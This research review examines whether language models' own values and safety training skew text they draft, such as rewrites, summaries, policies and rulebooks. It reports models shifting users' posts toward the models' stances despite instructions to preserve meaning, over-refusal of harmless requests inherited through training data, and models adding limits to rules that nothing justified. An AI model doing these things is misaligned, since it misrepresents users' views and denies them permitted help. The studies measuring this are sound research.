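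Claude answered each question five times in its original form. Pourdavood also rewrote each question as a request for advice. The question on homosexuality became a message from a parent in a traditional family whose 19-year-old son had just come out as gay.

Claude's survey answers correlated most strongly with the averages for Germany (0.86), the Netherlands (0.85) and New Zealand (0.84). The United States came 14th at 0.77, and the lowest correlations were with Pakistan (0.29) and Libya (0.28). Claude scored higher on self-expression than all 90 countries, just ahead of Denmark. It was close to Germany on the scale from traditional to secular values. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave nearly the same answers.

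Pourdavood added the sentence "I'm writing to you from [country]" to the requests for advice. The twelve countries were Sweden, Germany, the United States, Australia, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, India, Bangladesh, Nigeria and Egypt. Claude Sonnet 4 also rated each piece of advice on the survey's scale. A person who rated 40 of the responses agreed closely with its ratings.

Naming the country didn't change the rating in three quarters of the comparisons. When the rating did change, it moved toward the country's average 60% of the time, but no country produced a statistically significant overall shift. Pourdavood concludes that Claude changed its framing but kept its substantive positions.

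Even Claude's framing changed only modestly with the country the user named. Its mix of firm recommendations and more balanced advice stayed roughly the same, and it deferred to the user's culture or personal values in only 3.5% of responses. On gender and family, it made a firm recommendation in 80% of responses.

### Is the skew Western or peculiar to models?

On 31 of the 47 questions with enough data, Claude's answers fell outside the range of all 90 national averages. Claude rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 for justifiability, while the highest national average was 9.02. On a ten-point question about income equality, it answered 2, and no country averaged below 4.37. Claude departs from the world average in a Western direction, but simply absorbing Western culture should have put its answers among those of Western countries.

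Pourdavood describes these as positions "that no human population holds", which is true of national averages but could easily mislead. An average mixes people who answer 10 with people who answer 1, so a single person with firm views would also fall outside the range of national averages on many questions. One question asks whether the respondent would object to drug addicts as neighbors and allows only two answers, scored 1 and 2. National averages run from 1.01 to 1.64, so either answer would count as beyond every population. Pourdavood acknowledges that the ends of the scales may exaggerate how extreme Claude is and that people may moderate their answers out of ambivalence. The figure of 31 is therefore weak evidence that Claude's values are foreign to people, although it shows that Claude doesn't answer like a typical German or New Zealander.

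Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, provide broader evidence that models form a group of their own. They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with survey answers from about 95,000 people on ten basic values, such as power, tradition and self-direction. Most models were farther from their closest country than the two most dissimilar countries were from each other. The models also clustered tightly, especially those not released for download.

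Zhang and colleagues measured distances between whole distributions of answers, which avoids comparing one answer with an average. About 92% of the gap came from a difference in average values. They also report that 11 of 21 representative models varied less than any national population, but this is less surprising because repeated answers from one model are more like repeated interviews with one person than a survey of a country. The models responded to 625 specially designed scenarios. If these differed much from the survey's questions, the difference in method could explain some of the distance.

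The results don't fit a simple picture of Western liberalism either. Zhang and colleagues sorted people into five types. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was closest to the "Dynamic Challenger", which scores high on novelty, power and self-direction. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were closest to "Conventional Authority", which scores high on power and very low on novelty. Five types describe human values only coarsely, but two Claude models probably wouldn't match such different types if every model had the same Western profile.

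There is still good evidence that models lean toward Western values. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two questionnaires on moral values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and compared their answers with those of thousands of people in the two countries. All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the 19 questions from the World Values Survey, the Chinese models leaned less toward American answers than the American models did, but the difference was about a tenth the size of the overall lean. That comparison excluded five models that refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable.

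These findings are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, because a model can be far from every country and still be closer to the United States than to China. This lean toward the United States matters for drafting because models from both countries share it.

It's less clear that being Western best predicts a close match. In *Whose Values Prevail?*, Qi, Papyshev and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5 Instruct, an older OpenAI model, against survey data from 64 countries and territories. When they separated the five parts of WEIRD, national income predicted the match best, followed by being Western. Education, industrialization and democracy added nothing significant once the researchers accounted for the other factors. The model also represented Russia and major East Asian societies relatively well when it answered as a person from each country. A drafting model with this pattern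 might serve Japan better than a poorer country, a difference that a simple comparison of the West with everyone else would miss.

Some answers that look Western are also human-rights positions. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) examined the questions on which GPT-3.5's answers came closest to those of WEIRD countries. The model chose "never justified" when asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. Many people outside the West hold that view, and a developer might want a drafting model to apply it everywhere. Calling such an answer a cultural bias treats it like a preference for individual choice over family duty, which developers have much less reason to impose on everyone.

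The evidence fits a shared skew among models toward tolerance and personal freedom, in the same direction as Western values but, on some questions, further than Western countries go. The cause is uncertain. Pourdavood suggests that Claude's constitution pushes answers to the ends of the scales because a principle such as choosing the "least discriminatory" response sets no limit on how far to go, but says the experiment can't separate the constitution's effect from the effects of training data and human feedback. Zhang and colleagues found that models from several developers fell outside the human range, so Anthropic's constitution can't be the whole explanation.

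### Why asking for another culture sometimes works

In an earlier study, *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), Tao, Viberg and colleagues were more hopeful about changing a model's cultural outlook. They put ten survey questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and placed the answers on a map whose axes are the World Values Survey's two scales. When the prompt named no country, all five models' answers resembled those from English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) placed model answers in the map's Catholic European zone instead, so the exact location depends on the models and the method.

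Tao and colleagues then told each model that it was an average human being, born and living in a particular country. For the three GPT-4-era models, this moved the answers closer to the country's real position in 71 to 81% of 107 countries and territories. The average distance between GPT-4o's answers and the countries' positions fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and the distance for Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36.

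The share of countries with improved results does not measure the size of the improvement, and results for some countries got much worse. GPT-4o's usual answers were only 0.20 from Finland's position, but when it answered as a Finn, the distance grew to 2.43. The distance for Taiwan rose from 2.40 to 3.94. The model may have exaggerated what sets a country apart, or its information about the country may have been poor.

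Pourdavood's negative result may differ from Tao and colleagues' result because they asked the model to answer as someone from the country, while Pourdavood had the user mention living there. A model can predict what an average Egyptian would say about divorce without treating that view as good advice for an Egyptian user. The table compares these two studies with two others that named a country.

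| Study | What the model learned about the country | What it produced | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues | It was an average person born and living there | Survey answers | Closer match for 71–81% of countries with GPT-4-era models |
| Haslett and colleagues | It was Chinese or American | Survey answers | Slight shift toward the named country |
| Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL* | The user was from there | Decisions in open-ended dilemmas | Error fell by 1.4–6.3%, not significant |
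| Pourdavood | The user was writing from there | Personal advice | No significant shift |

The results from Agarwal and colleagues support this explanation. They told a small Llama model that the user was from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia or Zimbabwe, and its decisions barely moved toward that country's values. When they trained the model on examples built from real people's survey answers, the error fell by 15.7 to 27.7%. The model could therefore learn to act on other values, but telling it the user's nationality wasn't enough.

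GPT-4-turbo was tested in both kinds of experiment. Telling it to answer as a person from a given country improved its match for 81% of countries. But when Chiu and colleagues instructed it to favor either privacy or openness in their dilemmas, both instructions made it favor privacy more. Only a handful of dilemmas involved that conflict, so the result is fragile. Still, the two experiments suggest that a model may imitate other people's values fairly easily, while the values it uses in its own recommendations may be harder to change.

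The difference in request can't explain everything, because Haslett and colleagues also told models to take on a nationality and saw only a slight shift. Their models were mostly newer, and newer models may be harder to shift. They also used a shorter instruction than Tao and colleagues did and tested only two nationalities. Nobody has run Pourdavood's questions with Tao and colleagues' instruction, which would be the simplest way to settle this.

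The topic of the question also matters. Pourdavood selected the most divisive questions, and on some of them, following local opinion would mean endorsing unequal treatment. Agarwal and colleagues found that even training on survey answers barely changed their model's position on gender equality. They suggest that this topic may conflict with safety norms already built into the model. Claude also gave its firmest advice on gender equality.

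### From survey answers to drafted rules

Survey answers are indirect evidence of how a model drafts rules, because the model gives a number rather than pages of written rules. Tao and colleagues warn that answers to a values survey may not predict how a model behaves in everyday use, and call for tests with longer pieces of writing. A model that rates divorce as fully justifiable could still write an even-handed sub-rule for advising unhappy couples.

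Pourdavood's advice experiment is closer to drafting because Claude wrote several paragraphs, and Claude still kept its positions. But it was advising one person in its own voice, not writing instructions for another model.

Agarwal and colleagues had three models, including GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek-v3.2, draft scenarios from the survey answers of 2,000 real people in 20 countries. Each scenario came with one reply that fitted the person's values and one that didn't. In a test on five countries, a simple classifier used the difference between the two replies to identify the person's country 78% of the time, compared with 89% from the original survey answers and 20% from guessing. Local details in the drafts may reveal the country, although comparing two replies to the same scenario should remove some of these. The models evidently carried much of each person's outlook into their drafts, but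 their instructions described that outlook explicitly, which a broad principle doesn't do.

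## Do a model's opinions show in text it drafts for others?

A model could in theory keep the views it reports in surveys out of text it drafts for someone else. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do. The researchers told models to rewrite people's texts on contested topics without changing the meaning, then measured whether the opinions expressed changed anyway.

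### How the study measured a shift

The researchers gave nine models two tasks. In one, a model improved a post from SemEval, a collection of Twitter posts about abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In the other, it drafted a post from a one-sentence argument in UKP, a set of sentences from the internet on eight topics, including gun control and the death penalty. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, a proprietary OpenAI model, and eight open models from five developers. The researchers told them all to keep "the user's voice and meaning". They worded each request in three ways and collected five responses to each wording, so one odd draft couldn't decide the result.

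To score a text, they converted it into numbers that represent its meaning and compared these with the averages for human texts for and against the topic. A score near 1 means "in favor" and a score near 0 means "against". Together, five classifiers of this kind sorted about 90% of the UKP sentences and 87% of the SemEval posts correctly, but only 82% of the posts on feminism.

If the human text scores *x* and the model's version scores *y*, the shift is *β* = *y* − *x*. A model that simply made every post more forceful would push supportive posts up and opposing posts down, and in a balanced sample the two effects would roughly cancel. To estimate what remains, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects model for each topic and language model:

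*β* ~ 1 + original stance + (1 | human text) + (1 | prompt wording)

The "1" at the start is the intercept, the average shift after allowing for the writer's side, differences between texts and the wording of the request. An intercept above zero means the model pulls posts toward "in favor". However, if an editor only makes posts more forceful, its shifts on the two sides may not cancel. Posts on one side may start closer to the middle and so have more room to move, and the editor would then appear to favor that side.

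### Which way the posts moved

Gemma 3 12B shifted posts on all six SemEval topics, against atheism and in favor of the other five. Most of the other models did much the same. The main analysis left out rewrites that reversed the original post's position, because a user would probably reject them. These reversals are still informative, because more forceful wording alone can't explain them. The table shows how often they happened.

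| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against → in favor | Gemma 3 12B, in favor → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → in favor | GPT-5.6 Luna, in favor → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Abortion (SemEval) | 16.6% | 1.7% | 5.6% | 0.9% |
| Hillary Clinton | 11.7% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 0.5% |
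| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |

In a typical shift without a reversal, a feminist joked that wanting a better world "makes me ugly". Llama-3.1-8B rewrote this as a proud statement that advocating equality "makes me unapologetically beautiful", and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97. In a more drastic case, someone asked whether the country was "so desperate" that it would consider a woman over 60 for president. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, changed the question to whether people were "ready to embrace the power of experience", and the score rose from 0.035 to 0.985.

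Some reversals have causes other than opinion. One writer mocked a report of cracking ice and added a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. The model apparently missed the sarcasm and wrote an earnest call for climate action. A general tendency toward upbeat prose may explain more of the pattern. Gemma's average shift favored both Clinton and Trump, which is hard to explain as a political opinion. Posts in favor of atheism often attack religion, so an editor that softens attacks will move them toward religion. For example, when one writer said that Jesus "wasn't real", Gemma produced a post about how his story "continues to inspire".

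As a check, the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, and the shifts changed as expected. The shift in favor of abortion weakened and even reversed as the instruction became more conservative. The scores therefore respond to ideology, but we can't tell from this check how much of the ordinary shift comes from ideology and how much from tone. The difference matters for a drafting model because an opinion could make its rules favor one side, while a habit of tone might only make them sound warmer.

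### What a correlation of 0.41 predicts

Tsirtsis and colleagues also had each model complete a sentence about each topic beginning "I believe that", and scored the results in the same way. Across combinations of model and topic, the stated opinion correlated with the average shift at 0.41. The researchers conclude that a model's opinion influences its edits even when it is told to preserve meaning.

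A correlation of 0.41 means that stated opinion accounts for about 17% of the variation in the shifts (0.41²). If both measures were normally distributed, a model with an above-average opinion of a topic would also show an above-average shift about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A survey of a model's opinions is therefore a reasonable first warning, but it isn't enough to predict how the model will change text on a particular topic. On atheism, for example, the models stated positive opinions, but their edits made the text less favorable to it.

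The correlation is even weaker evidence about differences between models. The models had similar opinions and similar shifts, so most of the variation is probably between topics. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the model with the strongest view on gun control will slant posts about it the most. The same classifiers also scored the statements and the edits. If they tend to rate polished machine prose on some topic as supportive, both scores will rise together and inflate the correlation.

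The correlation also doesn't show that the opinion causes the shift. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data? (2025)* compared the political stances in training documents with those of models trained on them and found an average correlation of 0.88. The match was about as close before fine-tuning as after. Overlapping training data could give rival models both the same opinions and the same editing habits.

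### Drafting with less to go on

A model drafting from a broad principle has much less to work from than one editing a text that already takes a side, and several studies suggest that models add more of their own opinions when they have less to work from.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) had eight models from late 2024 write essays, blogs, poems and other texts about 212 political issues without telling them which side to take. Each model took the same stance in most of its texts on at least 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 issues, and on 111 of those its stance was positive or negative rather than neutral. Nearly everyone agrees on some of these 111 issues, such as domestic violence, but others are contested, such as gender-inclusive language. The more positively the model wrote about an issue by default, the less readily it wrote negatively when told to.

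The eight models were almost indistinguishable on most issues, which suggests a shared skew. Newer models differ more. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) adapted the test to 107 policy proposals from the Swedish election campaign. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, but ChatGPT more often wrote neutral or ambivalent text, and Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. A developer who switched between the first four would probably notice little change on these issues.

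The amount of input also affects how readers see the writer. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026)*, 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals, and one of three models wrote a paragraph for them. About 10,000 readers then rated these paragraphs and the writers' own, without knowing which were which. The model's version made writers seem more extreme by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, more confident by 7.8 and more optimistic by 9.6. Across 20 scales, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model was given only a number from 0 to 100 for the writer's agreement, 10.2 when it was given bullet points, and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph.

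Telling the model not to distort the writer's stance reduced the added extremity only from 7.4 to 6.2 points, which could have been chance. Human review was also a weak safeguard, since writers edited the model's paragraph only 23% of the time. But this study measured how much the model exaggerated each writer's own view, so it is evidence of a model's influence and not of its opinions.

A model may also make a text more neutral instead of exaggerating its view. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Extensive use of a model was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. People chose how much to use the model, so those who used it heavily may have had weaker views to begin with. Another possible explanation is that models strengthen a view they are given and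 write neutrally when they are given none. A broad principle could lead to either exaggeration or neutrality, depending on how clearly it points to an answer.

Abdulhai and colleagues also asked models to correct only the grammar of 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student had concluded that perhaps America wasn't ready for the cars. Claude Haiku wrote that America wasn't ready "until we can implement them efficiently", which turns an objection into a condition. The models also saw an expert's comments on each essay, which may have made them more likely to change more than the grammar.

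The wording of a brief can itself influence which side a model takes. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked ten models the same policy questions in the vocabulary of opposing camps, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms made open models switch sides in 16.9% of matched pairs and closed models in 4.2%.

Tsirtsis and colleagues found a similar effect in a deployed product, a feature on the social network X in which its model, Grok, explains posts to readers. When they reproduced the feature with 78 posts on abortion, Grok backed up pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones, by an estimated 24 percentage points. Most of the gap came from one line in X's published instructions, which called for "challenging mainstream narratives". Without that line, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Someone who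 looked only at Grok's output might have attributed the gap to the model's training.

### From one edit to a whole population

Small shifts could add up if many people use the same model. Tsirtsis and colleagues explored this with a standard model of how opinions spread, in which each person repeatedly averages their original opinion with what their contacts express:

*x*ᵢ(*t*+1) = *λ*·*x*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*)·Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ·*f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

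Here *λ* is stubbornness, *W*ᵢⱼ is the influence of person *j* on person *i*, and *f* is what the language model does to an opinion on its way to the reader. In the simplest case, *f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, so each edit pulls an opinion part of the way toward a fixed point *ν*. The language model then acts like an extra contact whom everyone shares and who never changes their mind. If people are equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the final shift in average opinion is

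(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)) × the average shift from a single edit

With *λ* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.9, the network almost doubles the effect of one edit (0.7/0.37 ≈ 1.9). The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 81,000 users. These used Gemma's measured shifts on abortion and had 60% of users pass their posts through the model. The final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift.

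That is the largest ratio across the settings tested, and it comes from a simulation in which adopters use the model for every post. Nobody measured whether real people's opinions changed. The mechanism also depends on people repeatedly influencing each other, which doesn't happen when an applying model reads a finished rulebook. A rulebook can spread a slant more directly, because a single slanted sub-rule can affect every conversation it covers.

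### Summaries of public deliberation

Developers may also want a model to summarize many people's opinions, for example before writing principles. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations? (2025)* tested 18 models on this using DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten public questions. A smaller model, trained on 3,600 sets of human ratings, scored the summaries from 0 to 1. Its scores correlated with human judgments at about 0.48, which is only moderate but well above the correlations for the other automated judges.

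The models' overall scores were close, from 0.550 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini. Their neutrality scores differed by only about 0.02. A better model would therefore help a little, mostly with coverage and detail.

To test whether summaries underrepresented minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Summaries were less representative of people who said yes. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs, slightly more than the difference between the best and worst models overall, and about 0.02 on how AI changes people's lives. When the researchers used software to identify unusual opinions, the average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. The gap for random groups of the same size was at most 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

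This is good evidence that the summaries underrepresent minority views, but weak evidence that the models' opinions are the reason. Any short summary of 1,000 comments has less room for rare views than for common ones, and the study had no human-written summaries for comparison. The scoring model may also have trouble recognizing an unusual view when a summary includes it. A drafting model that condenses many considerations into a few sub-rules could lose the rare ones in the same way, whatever its opinions.

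Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that such syntheses always depend on design choices and should be used to help people reflect, not to settle binding decisions. A summary that feeds into a rulebook is closer to the binding use, because the model that applies the rulebook has to follow it.

### From opinion posts to rules

Some of this evidence probably applies to rules as well. Telling a model to be faithful doesn't reliably keep its habits out of the text, and a principle gives it even less to follow than a bullet list does. Models from different developers also tend to shift text in the same direction, so the rules they write may be skewed the same way.

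The sizes of the shifts don't apply to sub-rules. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked for posts of two or three sentences, sometimes with a request to make them more engaging, and sub-rules don't need to be engaging. Many sub-rules also have no "for" or "against" side. A rule about when to recommend a doctor might be cautious or permissive, and a model's views on gun control are unlikely to predict which. Most importantly, measuring the shift in a post means subtracting the original opinion *x*, and a principle that leaves a question open provides no such opinion. A researcher therefore needs rules written by people as the baseline.

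A direct test would start with principles that bear on contested subjects, such as assisted dying or religion in schools. Several models, and people with known and varied views, would each write many rulebooks from the same brief. A single model would then apply every rulebook to pairs of opposing requests, such as help with a speech for assisted dying and help with a speech against it. Researchers would measure how differently it treats the two sides, and compare the difference under model-written rulebooks with the difference under human-written ones.

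Researchers could then check, within each subject, whether the models with the strongest stated opinions write the most lopsided rules. This would avoid the main weakness of the 0.41 correlation, which mixes differences between topics with differences between models. Researchers should also instruct some drafting models to hold strong views, as was done with Gemma, to confirm that the test can detect a slanted rulebook. If those models' rules produced unequal treatment and the ordinary models' rules didn't, that would be good evidence that opinions leak into rules much less than into posts.

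## Safety training and refusal in model-written policy examples

A drafting model's safety training could affect any rule about risk, whereas its opinions matter mainly for rules on contested subjects. Rules about risk need examples of the requests they cover, and developers train models to refuse many of those requests. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, describe how this problem came up at IBM. Their open tools let an organization write its own content policy and have a model generate examples from it.

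### IBM's policy format and pipeline

Each policy file covers a group of risks, such as violence. For each risk, the organization lists what a reply may and may not contain. It also chooses a type of reply and names an "exception". This is a code that other software can log or act on when something breaks the policy. The table condenses two of IBM's sample policies for a tourism application.

| | Minors asking about beer, where adults may drink | Any request about alcohol, where the law prohibits it |
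|---|---|---|
| Type of reply | Explicit refusal | Polite redirection |
| Reply cannot contain | Ways for minors to get alcohol or avoid age checks; encouragement; information that normalizes underage drinking | Any information about alcoholic drinks; bars or shops; recipes with alcohol |
| Reply may contain | The legal drinking age; effects on developing bodies; a polite refusal; prevention resources | An explanation that the topic is unavailable; non-alcoholic alternatives |

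These entries are sub-rules, and in IBM's trials people made the final decisions on them. The team prepared policies for 102 risks, five reviewers debated them, and a sixth person with real authority in the organization decided which to approve. The debate reduced the 102 to 80. The reviewers largely ignored the field for the type of reply, although it determines whether a user gets a refusal or information with a disclaimer.

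The model's job is to write examples, which it does in a five-stage pipeline:

1. A template turns the policy into a prompt, and a model writes questions that invite a violation, guided by a few sample questions.
2. Software removes near-duplicates.
3. Granite Guardian, an IBM model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, checks each question against the policy. The pipeline keeps only the unsafe ones.
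4. A model writes a refusal to each question, using the list of what a reply may contain.
5. Granite Guardian checks the refusals, and the pipeline keeps the safe ones.

### An observation without a measurement

Baracaldo and colleagues built the pipeline partly because asking a model for "unsafe" examples produces output that reflects "the generating model's alignment, not the target policy". This is plausible, since a request for a beef stew recipe with red wine violates the second alcohol policy, but a model asked for unsafe questions would be unlikely to write it.

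The researchers present this as a known difficulty and give no counts. They compared the pipeline with an earlier version that used no policy, but describe the results only informally. The new version filtered out harmless questions that resembled malicious ones. For some risks, open models struggled to write malicious questions, and the earlier version produced safe ones without warning. Safety training could explain this, but the researchers attribute it to a lack of knowledge. They don't compare generators with more and less safety training, which would help separate the two explanations.

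To address this, the pipeline puts the policy in the prompt and then checks the output against it. This should help, but the check relies on another model, Granite Guardian, to judge what counts as "normalizing" underage drinking, for example. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 such classifiers on examples drawn from more than 150 real safety policies. An earlier version of Granite Guardian caught 86% of the violations in finance but only 55% in code generation. The classifiers also tended to miss violations more often than they raised false alarms. In IBM's third stage, the pipeline discards a question when the classifier misses the violation, and borderline questions are probably the easiest to miss.

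### Missing cases and overly broad prohibitions

Safety training can distort a set of examples in two ways. A model may omit or soften the difficult cases. Asked for a question from a teenager who wants beer, it might write "Why is underage drinking harmful?", which doesn't test the policy. The model may also prohibit more than the policy does, for example by labeling a parent's question about alcohol and the teenage brain as a violation.

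Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, provide a rare count of rules left without tests. They used models to write tests for rules in eleven documents, including the specifications that OpenAI and Anthropic publish for their models. Of 489 rules that an assistant could follow or break in a single response, they left 88 (18%) untested because the tests would have had to ask for content that the model providers' usage policies prohibit. All but one of the 88 came from the developers' specifications. These gaps resulted from the usage policies rather than a model's reluctance, but reluctance would affect the tests in much the same way.

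Difficult cases can also disappear because a model refuses too little. For *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B write refusals to requests for political manipulation. On the first attempt, it failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 8,009 requests, about a fifth of the total. Repeated attempts left 79 unresolved. A pipeline that drops failures instead of retrying them would lose all 8,009 without anyone noticing, and they may be the hardest examples.

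### How over-refusal passes into a trained model

*Over-refusal* means turning down harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. The simplest way for a drafting model to pass it on is through bad examples. If it writes a harmless question when it should have written a malicious one, the pipeline still pairs the question with a refusal, and a model trained on the pair learns to refuse harmless questions. Baracaldo and colleagues cite over-refusal as a danger of training on such examples, and their third stage is meant to remove them.

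Correct examples of refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests. López-Ávila and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on refusals to manipulative political requests. Its refusal rate for such requests rose from 9% to 85%, and its rate of unsafe responses on three broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%. But its refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless requests that sound dangerous, also rose from 2% to 74%.

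In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) propose that models refuse harmless requests because training links refusal to all the wording of a harmful request, including the harmless parts. They rewrote harmful training requests to be harmless. For example, a request about how to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about how to get documents from a filing cabinet legally. A Llama 3 model refused 4% of the rewrites before training and 100% after training on refusals alone. After that training, it also refused 96% of vaguer versions, such as one about safely obtaining documents from an office.

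Adding harmless examples reduces over-refusal, but they need to be similar to the harmful ones. When Xue and colleagues mixed in about 22,000 general-purpose examples, the model still refused 96% of a set of grade-school math problems. With 248 harmless examples modeled on the harmful requests, it refused 1%, but more harmful requests got through, 8% instead of 1% on one test. López-Ávila and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Adding harmless counterparts of harmful political requests reduced over-refusal near the boundary from 33% to 4%, but also reduced refusal of the harmful requests from 92% to 88%.

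A drafting model's idea of the boundary between safe and unsafe requests could do the most damage here. A model that treats too many requests as unsafe may never write the harmless counterparts, or may label them as violations. IBM's pipeline produces no harmless counterparts because it keeps only unsafe questions and pairs each with a refusal. A model trained on this output alone would probably refuse some harmless requests. Baracaldo and colleagues say they successfully trained models on their data, but they publish no over-refusal rates.

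Student models don't always inherit a teacher model's over-refusal. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher model refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, but the student models that learned safety from it did not over-refuse. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing methods still do little to explain why correctly labeled training data can lead models to refuse harmless requests.

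In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), GPT-4o wrote the refusals, and models trained on them rejected more than 20% of prompts that only seemed toxic. This is good evidence that refusals written by one model can cause over-refusal in another. The experiments did not compare drafting models, though, and showing that the drafting model's own safety training makes the problem worse would require running the same experiment with several of them.

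### Choosing a different generator

Kang and colleagues used less safety-trained models to write the rule-breaking examples in Poly-Guard, presumably because models with more safety training would refuse or soften them. They then had each example rewritten as a harmless one on the same topic. IBM's pipeline lacks these harmless counterparts. But Kang and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the rules from the policy documents, so a safety-trained model still influenced what the rules prohibited.

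A generator with less safety training still has its own defaults. *Aegis2.0* (2025), which presents a safety dataset, reports that an older model complied with so many harmful requests that the data contained too few refusals. A second model wrote 5,200 refusals and redirections to correct the balance. Generators with less safety training aren't always necessary. *PolicyAlign* (2026) describes a method that uses a frontier model such as GPT-5.4 to write requests that violate a given policy.

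### Refusing requests and refusing change

Calling all these habits "caution" may not predict whether a model will write cautious rules. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) illustrates a similar problem with political labels. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire for Swiss voters and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. The models agreed most with the left. Barmettler then put 48 real referendum proposals to nine leading models, eight of which answered often enough to analyze. These eight had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party on the questionnaire, but they agreed with the Centre party 22 points more than with the Social Democrats on the referendums.

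Barmettler concludes that the models favor progressive principles but vote as centrists on concrete measures. The contrast is less clear than this suggests, because the questionnaire also asked about specific proposals, such as a national minimum wage, and allowed four answers where the referendums allowed two. Still, labeling the models left-wing based on the questionnaire would have led to poor predictions of their votes.

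Grok voted no on 94% of the proposals and Mistral on 83%, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Barmettler interprets this as an aversion to change. The other six models showed no significant tendency either way. However, Mistral voted yes 17% of the time in German but 82% in Romansh, although it refused to answer 42% of the Romansh questions. A general aversion to change should not depend on the language, so at least part of Mistral's result may be a habit of answering "no" to short questions in German.

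A default against change could still affect rules. If a principle tells an AI agent to manage a company's files responsibly, one drafting model might require approval for every change, and another only for changes the agent can't undo. A model that tends to favor the status quo might choose the stricter rule, but voting on a bill is a very different task from drafting rules, and nobody has tested the connection. The effect also wouldn't be uniform, since some model-written constitutions grant AI agents a right to modify themselves.

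Resisting change also differs from refusing requests. In the main test, Google's Gemini refused to vote on 98% of the proposals, while Grok voted on all of them and rejected nearly all. The two models might write quite different rules, even though both could seem cautious.

### Has anyone counted the prohibitions?

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether safety training makes model-written rules more restrictive, so the evidence for that claim is indirect. Researchers could test it by giving several drafting models the same principles and counting the prohibitions, hedges and referrals to professionals in the sub-rules they write.

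Studies of model-written policies usually don't measure the effects of safety training. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a model research and draft whole moderation policies from one-sentence definitions. They scored each policy by how well other models moderated content with it. Their measure combines missed violations with false alarms, so a policy that prohibits too much could get the same score as one that prohibits too little.

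In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) come closer, though with a rule for a self-driving system. They asked eight versions of language models to correct the rule so that it matched 198 simulated drives. All eight corrected rules matched every drive, but the models tended to add limits that nothing in the brief justified. One kind of change turned a requirement that a value exceed 0 into one that it lie between 0 and 8. On a scale where 1 means the smallest necessary edit, experts gave GPT-5's "Thinking" mode 0.9 and its "Instant" mode 0.4. The original rule had approved drives that failed, so any correction had to tighten it somewhat, and results from a single rule can't establish a general habit.

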